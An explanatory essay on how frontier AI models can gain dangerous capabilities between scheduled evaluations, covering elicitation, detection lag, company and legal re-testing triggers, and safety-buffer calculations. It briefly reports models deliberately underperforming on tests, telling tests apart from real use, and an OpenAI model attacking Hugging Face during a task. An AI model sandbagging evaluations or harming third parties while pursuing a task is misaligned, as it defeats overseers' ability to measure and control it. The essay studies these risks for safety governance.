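# Detecting AI capabilities that appear between scheduled evaluations

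## How can an AI system gain abilities after it has been tested?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on managing such risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do unaided. Companies typically run the tests during training, before release and again afterwards. Each result applies to one version of a model, using one set of tools, on the tasks the testers thought to try, so it can go out of date.

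A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluation round is a full, scheduled set of these tests that ends in a judgement about risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body, describes the methods used in a round. The quickest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can often stop there. If the comparison does not settle the matter, testers look for skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as the laboratory technique that a novice lacks. The most demanding method is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous project, some with the model's help and some without.

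The judgement depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer sets in advance and at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while a model at the Critical threshold would create a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

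### One model, from training to update

A developer first pre-trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

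Testers evaluate a particular checkpoint of a model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran four biology benchmarks on the more recent of two pre-release checkpoints, and it scored higher on virology than every other model SecureBio had tested. The earlier checkpoint might have scored differently. Testers may also learn little from running a benchmark very early, before a model has had its later training.

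That later training is called post-training. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or rewards it for good answers, and typically alternates between training and testing until the model meets its specifications. Evaluators have to get the model to show the most it can do by using prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computation, which they call elicitation. Refusals alone can hide much of what a model can do. On two of SecureBio's tests, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 declined between 35% and 90% of the questions, but did better than the new checkpoint on the questions they answered.

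Most AI products combine a model with a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can carry out tasks as well as describe them. Staff at the company may use the resulting system before anyone else does, and outsiders know least about this stage. The company then releases the model, either by providing access through its own servers or by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download.

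The model continues to change after it has been tested. OpenAI reported that it continued testing during the deployment of GPT-5.6. When it updated that line in August 2026, OpenAI made a new assessment and judged that neither of the models involved reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Four routes to a new ability

An ability can appear after a test because the developer trained the model further, someone found a better way to use the same weights, the conditions of use changed, or the model already had the ability but nobody tested for it. Different people can notice it in each case.

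Further training is the most obvious way an AI system can gain abilities after it has been tested. The GPT-5.6 update, for example, changed a released model line, so OpenAI had to evaluate it again. A series of modest fine-tuning updates can add up to a large change in abilities without the expense of a new pre-training run. The developer is best placed to notice, because until release only it has the new checkpoint, and outside testers see only what it chooses to show them.

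A system can also gain abilities without any change to its weights, when people learn to use it better. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had one model build a scaffold to raise another model's benchmark scores. The builder saw a random 2% of the benchmark and was told to study the failures and refine the scaffold before a final run on the full set. Models can therefore search for better scaffolds even when no skilled person has time to do it. Extra computation can also help, particularly with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Meta's policy 25% for its treatment of improvements made after training, partly because it lacked detail on this point.

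Anyone with access to the system, including customers, academics and criminals, can make this kind of discovery. The developer may see the queries without recognising what the scaffold behind them enables the system to do, and a finder with bad intentions will not report it.

A model can also gain abilities when its conditions change and it gets something it did not have during the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that earlier findings become incomplete when a deployment acquires new tools or responsibilities. Under part of OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology, a model qualifies if someone can connect it to equipment that then finishes making a biological threat without human intervention, so a new kind of automated laboratory could matter as much as a new model.

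Access to fine-tuning is another such change. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from the output of stronger ones. Using several models together can also add abilities. Testers usually examine one model in isolation, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker could pair a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out. A test of one copy of a model can similarly miss what many copies can do by dividing up a long task. Whoever makes a change knows about it, but a business that connects a model to its own systems may never have read the evaluation that its new tools have made obsolete. Once a developer has released the weights, the changes happen on other people's computers, outside any monitoring, so no one is well placed to notice them.

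Finally, a system may have abilities that no test looked for, because evaluators can only test for threats they have thought of. Most policies concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has also learned from genomic data and might spot a biological threat that people would miss.

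On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). This may be an example of an ability that was not tested for, but the case is only suggestive because the companies may already have been testing for it as part of their work on cyberattacks. Specialists who try a model on real problems in their own field are the most likely to notice an untested ability. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. OpenAI could report this result because someone had made the proteins and checked.

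### Why a passed test gives a lower bound

A model passes a test for dangerous capabilities when it fails to do the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much, but failing may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers did not find a way to bring it out.

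A little notation makes the reasoning plain. Let s(m, e) be the score of model m under a method of elicitation e, where a method is some combination of prompt, scaffold, computation and fine-tuning. The model's full ability is its best score over every possible method. Testers try only some methods, so, leaving aside lucky guesses and leaked test questions:

max of s(m, e) over the methods tried ≤ max of s(m, e) over all methods

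A test measures what an AI system can do with the best setup the testers found. Nobody has a principled way to measure how much more it could do with a better setup, because testers who run out of improvements to try can't tell whether any remain.

A model's score can rise sharply after its first test, even if its weights don't change. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Project Naptime, an effort by Google researchers, then placed a new scaffold around the same model, which exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. If someone had set a threshold at 50%, the model would have been below it in the first test and above it in the second. This is an extreme case, and on other benchmarks the same models have improved more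 gradually as people learned to use them.

A model can learn a skill from documents or worked examples that a user puts in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might look safe but still be able to learn what it lacks this way.

When the worry is human misuse, a good reply is that a developer only needs to know what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could do under ideal handling. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse and permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, but they doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough. The evaluators' advantage also disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. The reply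 does not apply to a model that acts autonomously against its developer's wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out, or deliberately underperform in the test. Deliberate underperformance has become harder to dismiss because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In its policy, as quoted by METR, OpenAI treats any single effort at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In the August 2026 update, however, OpenAI explained that it tests models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The two statements are compatible if "upper bound" means the result at the highest available reasoning setting. That result is useful to know, but it is a maximum only over reasoning effort, with the scaffold and tools fixed as OpenAI chose them.

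Even the lower bound needs careful interpretation. Models often do worse in practice than in tests because real work is messier than a benchmark. A success shows that a model can do the tested task under the tested conditions, but not whether that ability carries over to a real attack.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failure to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That seems right for a brief test but too strict for a long one. If several skilled teams use fine-tuning and good scaffolds and the model still scores far below a threshold, it is less likely that the model can exceed that threshold, though the chance is not zero. This evidence weakens over time because new elicitation methods keep appearing after the test ends.

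### Crossing, detection and response

Three dates describe what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The crossing is the date on which the model first has the ability, detection is the date on which evaluators discover this, and response is the date on which adequate safeguards are in place. The detection lag is the time from crossing to detection. An invented example shows how it accumulates:

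| Date | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A new scaffold lifts a released model to the threshold | Crossing |
| 1 June | The next evaluation round begins | |
| 15 June | Evaluators conclude that the model has reached the threshold | Detection |
| 1 July | The developer has stronger safeguards working | Response |

The detection lag here is 106 days, made up of 92 days waiting for the round to begin and 14 days of testing. Safeguards follow 16 days later, so the model spends 122 days above the threshold without them. Two weeks of testing is realistic. The Frontier Model Forum says benchmark comparisons take days, and tests for bottleneck skills take a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, or longer if the first findings call for it.

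It is more useful to date a crossing from the moment when someone with realistic access could first have produced the dangerous performance with the methods and tools that existed then. A new checkpoint therefore crosses when the developer saves it, and an old model with unchanged weights crosses when the necessary scaffold or laboratory equipment becomes available. The model in the table could be said to have had the ability since its training ended, because the right scaffold would always have worked, but that date is less useful. If no test looked for an ability, the crossing may have happened long before anyone thought to check, and the lag includes all of that time. The lag ends only when evaluators know about the ability, so it continues even if an attacker finds the ability first.

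Sometimes people other than the developer have to respond to a new capability. Matishak and Martin reported that after the encryption disclosures, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Developers can also respond before they detect a capability. In 2025 several released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. If a model's weights are downloadable, it may be too late to respond after release, because a developer that then detects that the model has crossed a capability threshold cannot recall the copies.

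## When do developers and laws require a new test?

In the invented example above, 92 of the 106 days of detection lag passed before anyone began a new test. The rules that require a developer to test again determine how long such a wait can last. Each rule has a trigger, which is a condition that makes a new test due, such as a date or a rise in training computation. METR found rules on the timing of tests in nine of the twelve company policies it compared, but none in the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

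Some of these rules require a developer to run a test, while others only require it to publish or file a document about risk, which it could in principle write from old results.

### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger for a new test is a fixed schedule. A developer that has to test every six months will do so even if nobody suspects that anything has changed. If an outsider builds a better scaffold for an old model, the schedule may be the only reason the developer tests that model again. But the schedule doesn't depend on what the model can do, so an ability that appears the day after one round of tests can go unexamined until the next.

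A trigger based on effective compute ties the test to the size of the change instead. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used one until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines effective compute through performance. Let C₀ be the computation that went into training a baseline model, and let C* be the computation the developer would have needed, with the same methods, to match the new model's scores on the relevant tasks. The rise in effective compute is then

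K = C* / C₀

A developer that doubles its training computation and makes its algorithms twice as efficient gets a K of about 4. Since developers choose how much computation to use, they can anticipate this trigger and book testers in advance.

A compute trigger misses gains that come without further training, such as the one GPT-4 Turbo made with Project Naptime's scaffold. It can also miss a large gain in one narrow skill. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, so such a gain could have little effect on the overall measure. Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept and its measurement an open research question.

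Developers can also make measured capability the trigger, by using a quick test to decide whether to run a more thorough one. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6 Astra. An early assessment suggested that the model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and on 7 August 2026 the company announced a pause in internal work on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that staff then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before the company announced its finding on 1 September. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a precursor capability in the same way. Once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would start testing for the more worrying ability to automate AI research.

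In principle, measured capability is the best trigger for a new test, because it covers gains from training, scaffolds and extra computation alike. But someone first has to run a short test of the right skill and get the model to do its best. If the developer elicits poorly in the short test, the model will score too low to trigger the full one.

A change in how people can use a model is another reason to test it again. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in force since 2025, covers significant changes of this kind, such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model or publishing its weights. This works for changes the developer makes itself, but does little about customers who connect the model to new equipment or people who modify downloaded weights.

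Finally, a developer may test again because something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI then paused some work in which its models could run code or reach the internet, and introduced continuous security testing. An incident can reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test for. By then, though, someone may already have been harmed, and the developer will not hear about an attacker who uses a model quietly.

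### The rise and fall of the compute trigger

The first company policies often used compute triggers. Anthropic's original policy, of September 2023, required comprehensive tests after each fourfold rise in effective compute, or after three months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, set the threshold at a twofold rise. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. These thresholds served much the same purpose but ranged from twofold to sixfold, which suggests that nobody had a firm basis for any of them.

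Anthropic required a new test after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and it also wanted a safety buffer. Its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute short of the dangerous level. If the tests worked, a model that passed could not reach that level before the next test was due. However, testers did not know how much more effective compute would bring a model to a threshold, and the scheme depended on their knowing this.

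In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval for accumulated improvements from three months to six. In an account from that month on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. The delay had let staff improve their elicitation, and the company extended the interval to avoid rushed work. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic gives a similar reason, that the three-month deadline led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

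Doubling the interval was a large response to missing a deadline by three days, but the concern about quality was justified. Anthropic admitted in the same account that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. A frequent test with poor elicitation gives a weak lower bound on a model's capabilities and may give false reassurance. Anthropic could have kept a light test every three months and run a thorough one every six. Instead, it adopted a preliminary assessment "as needed", with no set interval.

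In the same review, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. If neither condition held, no further testing was necessary, although the company's Responsible Scaling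 Officer could still order it. If either held, staff would ideally finish comprehensive testing and reach a decision within about a month. They also had to forecast informally how much the model might improve through further training and elicitation before the next round of testing.

The pace of training determined which condition came first. In an example in the current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63 of a year, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would come first. With a single very large training run, the fourfold condition would come first.

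Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the compute trigger. The fourfold figure now appears only in the changelog. Anthropic also dropped its promise to keep its own risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

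### The rules now in force

Under version 3.4 of its policy, dated July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and some that only its staff use. The report must describe each model's evaluations and their results, but the policy sets no limit on how old those evaluations can be. Several reports could therefore rely on the same old evaluations of a released model, although such reports would be open to criticism.

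Anthropic can also end a Risk Report's coverage up to 30 days before publishing it. If it released a modest new model the day after one report's coverage ended, and published the next report six months after that one, the first Risk Report to cover the model could come out about seven months after the model's release.

Two further rules require Anthropic to publish an analysis of a model between reports. The first applies when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second gives it 30 days to publish after determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment (a model acting against its developer's wishes where it could do serious damage) or from automated research. Both rules depend on measured capability, but they set no numerical threshold for "significantly",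 and Anthropic makes the judgement itself.

In the spring, version 3.1 of the policy applied the rule for internal models to significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. By July, the rule covered only misalignment and automated research. The narrower rule has some logic, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, but this reasoning is weaker if someone steals the weights.

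*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It also says that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice. That is a fair defence of dropping the fourfold threshold, which nobody could measure well. But outsiders could at least ask whether a fourfold rise had happened, and it is harder to hold a company to "significantly more capable". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

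OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no fixed interval between tests. It applies to new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, including significant AI agents that only the company's staff use. In August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical threshold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of the document dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first drawn up that year (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

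OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, shows the likely direction of the rewrite. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which they reward a model for good answers. This would reverse the usual default, since most timing rules let a developer continue until a trigger stops it. The proposals were still guidelines, and OpenAI was working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

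Google DeepMind also moved away from a compute multiple. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from 2025, the company regularly tests its most powerful models with early-warning evaluations. It sets their alert thresholds low enough to trigger if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test. This builds the buffer into the test, but it works only if someone can estimate how much a model might improve between tests. Microsoft checks its models every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or earlier if performance has risen sixfold, using computation as a guide to performance.

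The most detailed public rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 1.2, a company runs lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it chooses. These can be based on time, training computation, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model. The company must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market. Under Measure 3.5, it must then monitor the model to learn whether the assessment still holds.

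Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more computation at the time of use, a serious incident, or new evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the company is changing the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version to the public. For its most capable models, it must also send regulators an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, but it may not know whether they have changed without a new test.

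California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they communicate to the state. Because the clause covers "any" assessment, it applies to assessments developers have already made and does not require new ones. The law also requires a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

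| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Calendar | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Measured capability | Publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding significantly greater misalignment or research risks in an internal one |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Measured capability, changed conditions | Evaluate new or changed deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold |
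| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Measured capability | Test regularly against alert thresholds, with no stated interval |
| Microsoft | Calendar | Check every six months |
| Naver | Calendar, effective compute | Test every three months, or earlier after a sixfold rise |
| EU Code of Practice | All five | Run light tests at self-chosen points, make a full assessment before release or when the old one fails, and update reports on top models every six months |
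| California SB 53 | Calendar, changed conditions | Summarise internal-use assessments every three months, and report publicly on new or substantially modified models |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

### A jump five weeks after a full round

Suppose a developer finishes a full evaluation round and files all its required reports on 1 June. On 6 July, it saves a checkpoint that does much better than the previous one on routine tests. Staff start using the new checkpoint in their work, but the developer has no immediate plan to release it.

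Under Anthropic's old version 2.2, the timing of full tests would have depended on what caused the improvement. If it came from a large pre-training run that had raised effective compute at least fourfold, full tests would have been due, ideally with a decision by about 6 August. If it came from fine-tuning, the company could have argued that the six-month condition applied. The tests would then have started on 1 December and finished around the end of the year, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer stepped in.

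Under version 3.4, the need for a new analysis depends on which ability improved and no longer on what caused the improvement. If the checkpoint has become much better at AI research, and the company determines on 20 July that this poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis by 19 August. If the checkpoint has instead become much better at virology, and the company sees no new risk from misalignment or automated research, none of these rules requires a published analysis while the model stays inside the company. The next Risk Report, due by 1 December, can also omit the model unless the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

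OpenAI's framework would require the earliest test, at least for an AI agent that substantially advances the frontier. The company would have to evaluate the agent before significant internal use, which in this case means by 6 July. The September guidelines would go further and delay the training run itself until the documentation was ready. At Google DeepMind, the timing would depend on when the next early-warning evaluation fell. Naver would test by 1 September, or immediately if performance had risen sixfold, and a six-month check like Microsoft's would fall on 1 December.

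The law adds fairly little. A signatory of the EU code would have to run a light test if the checkpoint reached a trigger point the company had chosen, and would have to complete a full assessment before release. In California, the next quarterly summary would be due on 1 September, but the company would have nothing to summarise about the new checkpoint if it had not assessed it. New York's law would not apply without an incident.

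Anthropic's 30-day period starts only when the company reaches a conclusion about the model, so a developer that delayed examining the checkpoint would also delay the deadline. A rule with a fixed date avoids this problem but can be slow. The earliest fixed date on which any of these rules would require a test is Naver's, 57 days after the checkpoint appeared.

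## What must be true about the pace of change for a fixed schedule to work?

Testing models every six months is safe only if no model can go from harmless to dangerous in less time than that. This requires capabilities to grow smoothly and no faster than some known rate. A precursor capability, a lesser ability that testers can measure, must also appear before the dangerous one. Finally, the measure used to schedule tests, whether months or effective compute, must track changes in what the models can do.

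*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a longer list of such assumptions and argues that regulators should make developers justify each one. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could meet some of them. For example, a company could probably track everything that feeds into a model's abilities, including data quality and architecture changes as well as computation. But nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability, or how large it will be. Forecasters also have no track record of making such predictions, and there may not be enough model generations to build one before dangerous models arrive.

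### Warning in time, too late or not at all

Barnett and Thiergart describe three scenarios for a developer that tests at intervals. For example, the precursor could be the ability to break into a weakly defended computer network, and the dangerous ability could be breaking into a hardened one.

If all goes as intended, a round of tests shows that a model can break into the weak network, and the developer then strengthens its safeguards before any model can break into the hardened one.

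The tests may instead be too infrequent. In that case, the precursor does appear first, but the gap between it and the later capability is smaller than the developer expected, and a model crosses the whole gap between two rounds of testing.

The dangerous ability may also arrive at the same time as its precursor, or without it, leaving no warning period. A single cause, such as a better elicitation method or a training breakthrough, could improve both at once.

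Testing more often helps if the tests were too far apart. If a dangerous capability appears without a warning period, more frequent tests only help people discover it sooner after it appears.

To guard against misuse by outsiders, a developer can also test the finished model thoroughly before release and hold it back if necessary, even if the ability came as a surprise. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, provided that nobody steals the weights first. Testing before release doesn't help with a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since training such a model and using it inside the company may already be dangerous. It also doesn't help with abilities that appear after release, so in both cases the schedule itself has to work.

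### How large the safety buffer has to be

Suppose ability doubles every D months. Evaluators raise an alarm when it reaches level W, and it becomes dangerous at a higher level L. The safety buffer is the ratio B = L / W. Evaluation rounds begin every I months, testing takes T months, and the developer then needs R months to put safeguards in place.

In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after a round has begun, too late for testers to see it. It improves for I months until the next round, for T months while they test it, and for R months while the developer responds. The safeguards come in time only if

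B ≥ 2^((I + T + R) / D)

Putting numbers on this requires a measure of ability that grows regularly. No such measure exists for most dangerous abilities, but time horizons can stand in. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's older estimate was that the horizon doubled every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), derives a doubling time of about four months from METR's data, counting only tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

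| Doubling time | Growth over six months | Growth over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8× | 2.4× |
| 4 months | 2.8× | 4.8× |
| 89 days (2.92 months) | 4.2× | 8.5× |

The last column adds three months to a six-month interval, say one for testing and two for safeguards. If models became dangerous once they could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, a developer on this schedule would have to raise the alarm at about 16 hours with a doubling time of seven months, about 8 hours with four months, and less than 5 hours with 89 days.

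The same condition gives the longest safe interval for a given buffer:

I ≤ D × log₂ B − T − R

With a fourfold buffer and 3 months for testing and response, the developer could wait 11 months between rounds if ability doubled every 7 months, 5 months if it doubled every 4 months, and 2.8 months if it doubled every 89 days. With a twofold buffer, the first two intervals shrink to 4 months and 1 month, and at the fastest rate even continuous testing would be too slow, because the model would use up the buffer before the developer finished testing and responding.

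Anthropic's original scheme, described above, had a sixfold buffer and required a new test after every fourfold rise in effective compute. That left room for a further rise of 6 / 4 = 1.5 times during testing and response. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the example in the company's current policy, that rise would take ln 1.5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.18 of a year, or about 67 days, which is tight but not unreasonable.

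The condition is too strict in assuming that the model keeps improving while people test it and build safeguards. A developer can stop training or keep the new version out of use, as OpenAI did with some of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Such a pause stops most of the improvement while it lasts, but outsiders can still use better scaffolds to improve a model that is already public.

In another respect the condition is too lenient, because it assumes that testers measure ability exactly. When METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the truth lay at the top of that range, the estimate was too low by a factor of 5.5. That alone is more than nine months of growth at a four-month doubling time. The buffer has to cover both, so if testers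 may be understating ability by a factor e, the requirement becomes

B ≥ e × 2^((I + T + R) / D)

The error is getting larger, mostly because test suites contain few very long tasks. AISI's narrow cyber suite has only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt, so these tasks could not measure how much further its abilities went. METR's most recent update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

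Time horizons are also an imperfect stand-in. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate both what models can do in real work and how fast they improve at it, because benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark. The claim about what models can do has good support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is a much shorter horizon than the 12 hours METR had measured for a model released in February. If growth in real work is slower too, a six-month schedule has more room than the table suggests, at least for messy tasks. But breaking into a network resembles a benchmark task more than it resembles research, since the attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

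### Is there a limit on the growth rate?

Since D is in the exponent, a schedule depends heavily on the growth rate. Setting one requires an upper limit on that rate over the coming interval, which a past average does not provide. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was twelve hours, 2.4 times the roughly five hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.5. At a seven-month doubling time, that increase would have taken nine months. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too conservative.

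The rate for cyber tasks changed just as quickly. AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two models beat the February trend too. A developer that used the November figure for a nine-month cycle would have set a buffer of 2.2, but by February it would have needed 3.8.

METR has also looked for a change of pace inside Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks. It published their report in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company had advanced 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmark results since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Such a speed-up multiplies the exponent in the buffer condition. If it applied to time horizons that had been doubling every seven months, the buffer for a nine-month cycle would rise from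 2.4 to 5.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 12.

Outsiders can't check that result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it might have helped competitors. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. The figure also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, a regulator who sets test intervals from public results will be using an outdated growth rate.

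Growth could slow down instead. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizable part of their computation for reinforcement learning and could no longer raise that share so quickly. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that judgement. If growth did slow, a cautious developer would have run some unnecessary tests, which is a much smaller mistake than running too few.

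### Smooth gains and sudden results

Researchers have argued for years about whether AI abilities grow smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On tasks such as three-digit addition, scores stayed close to zero across a wide range of model sizes, then rose sharply in larger models.

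Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the sharpness of these jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic test that accepts only perfect answers gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose gradually with model size. Larger test sets also showed that small models sometimes succeeded at tasks where they had seemed to score zero.

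The reply matters for schedules because smooth progress can be extrapolated. Snell and colleagues later tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned weaker models on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, in models that otherwise did no better than chance. From the pattern they could predict, in the best case, whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range is roughly equal to Anthropic's old test interval, so it leaves no margin for testing and response. The tasks were also ordinary language benchmarks.

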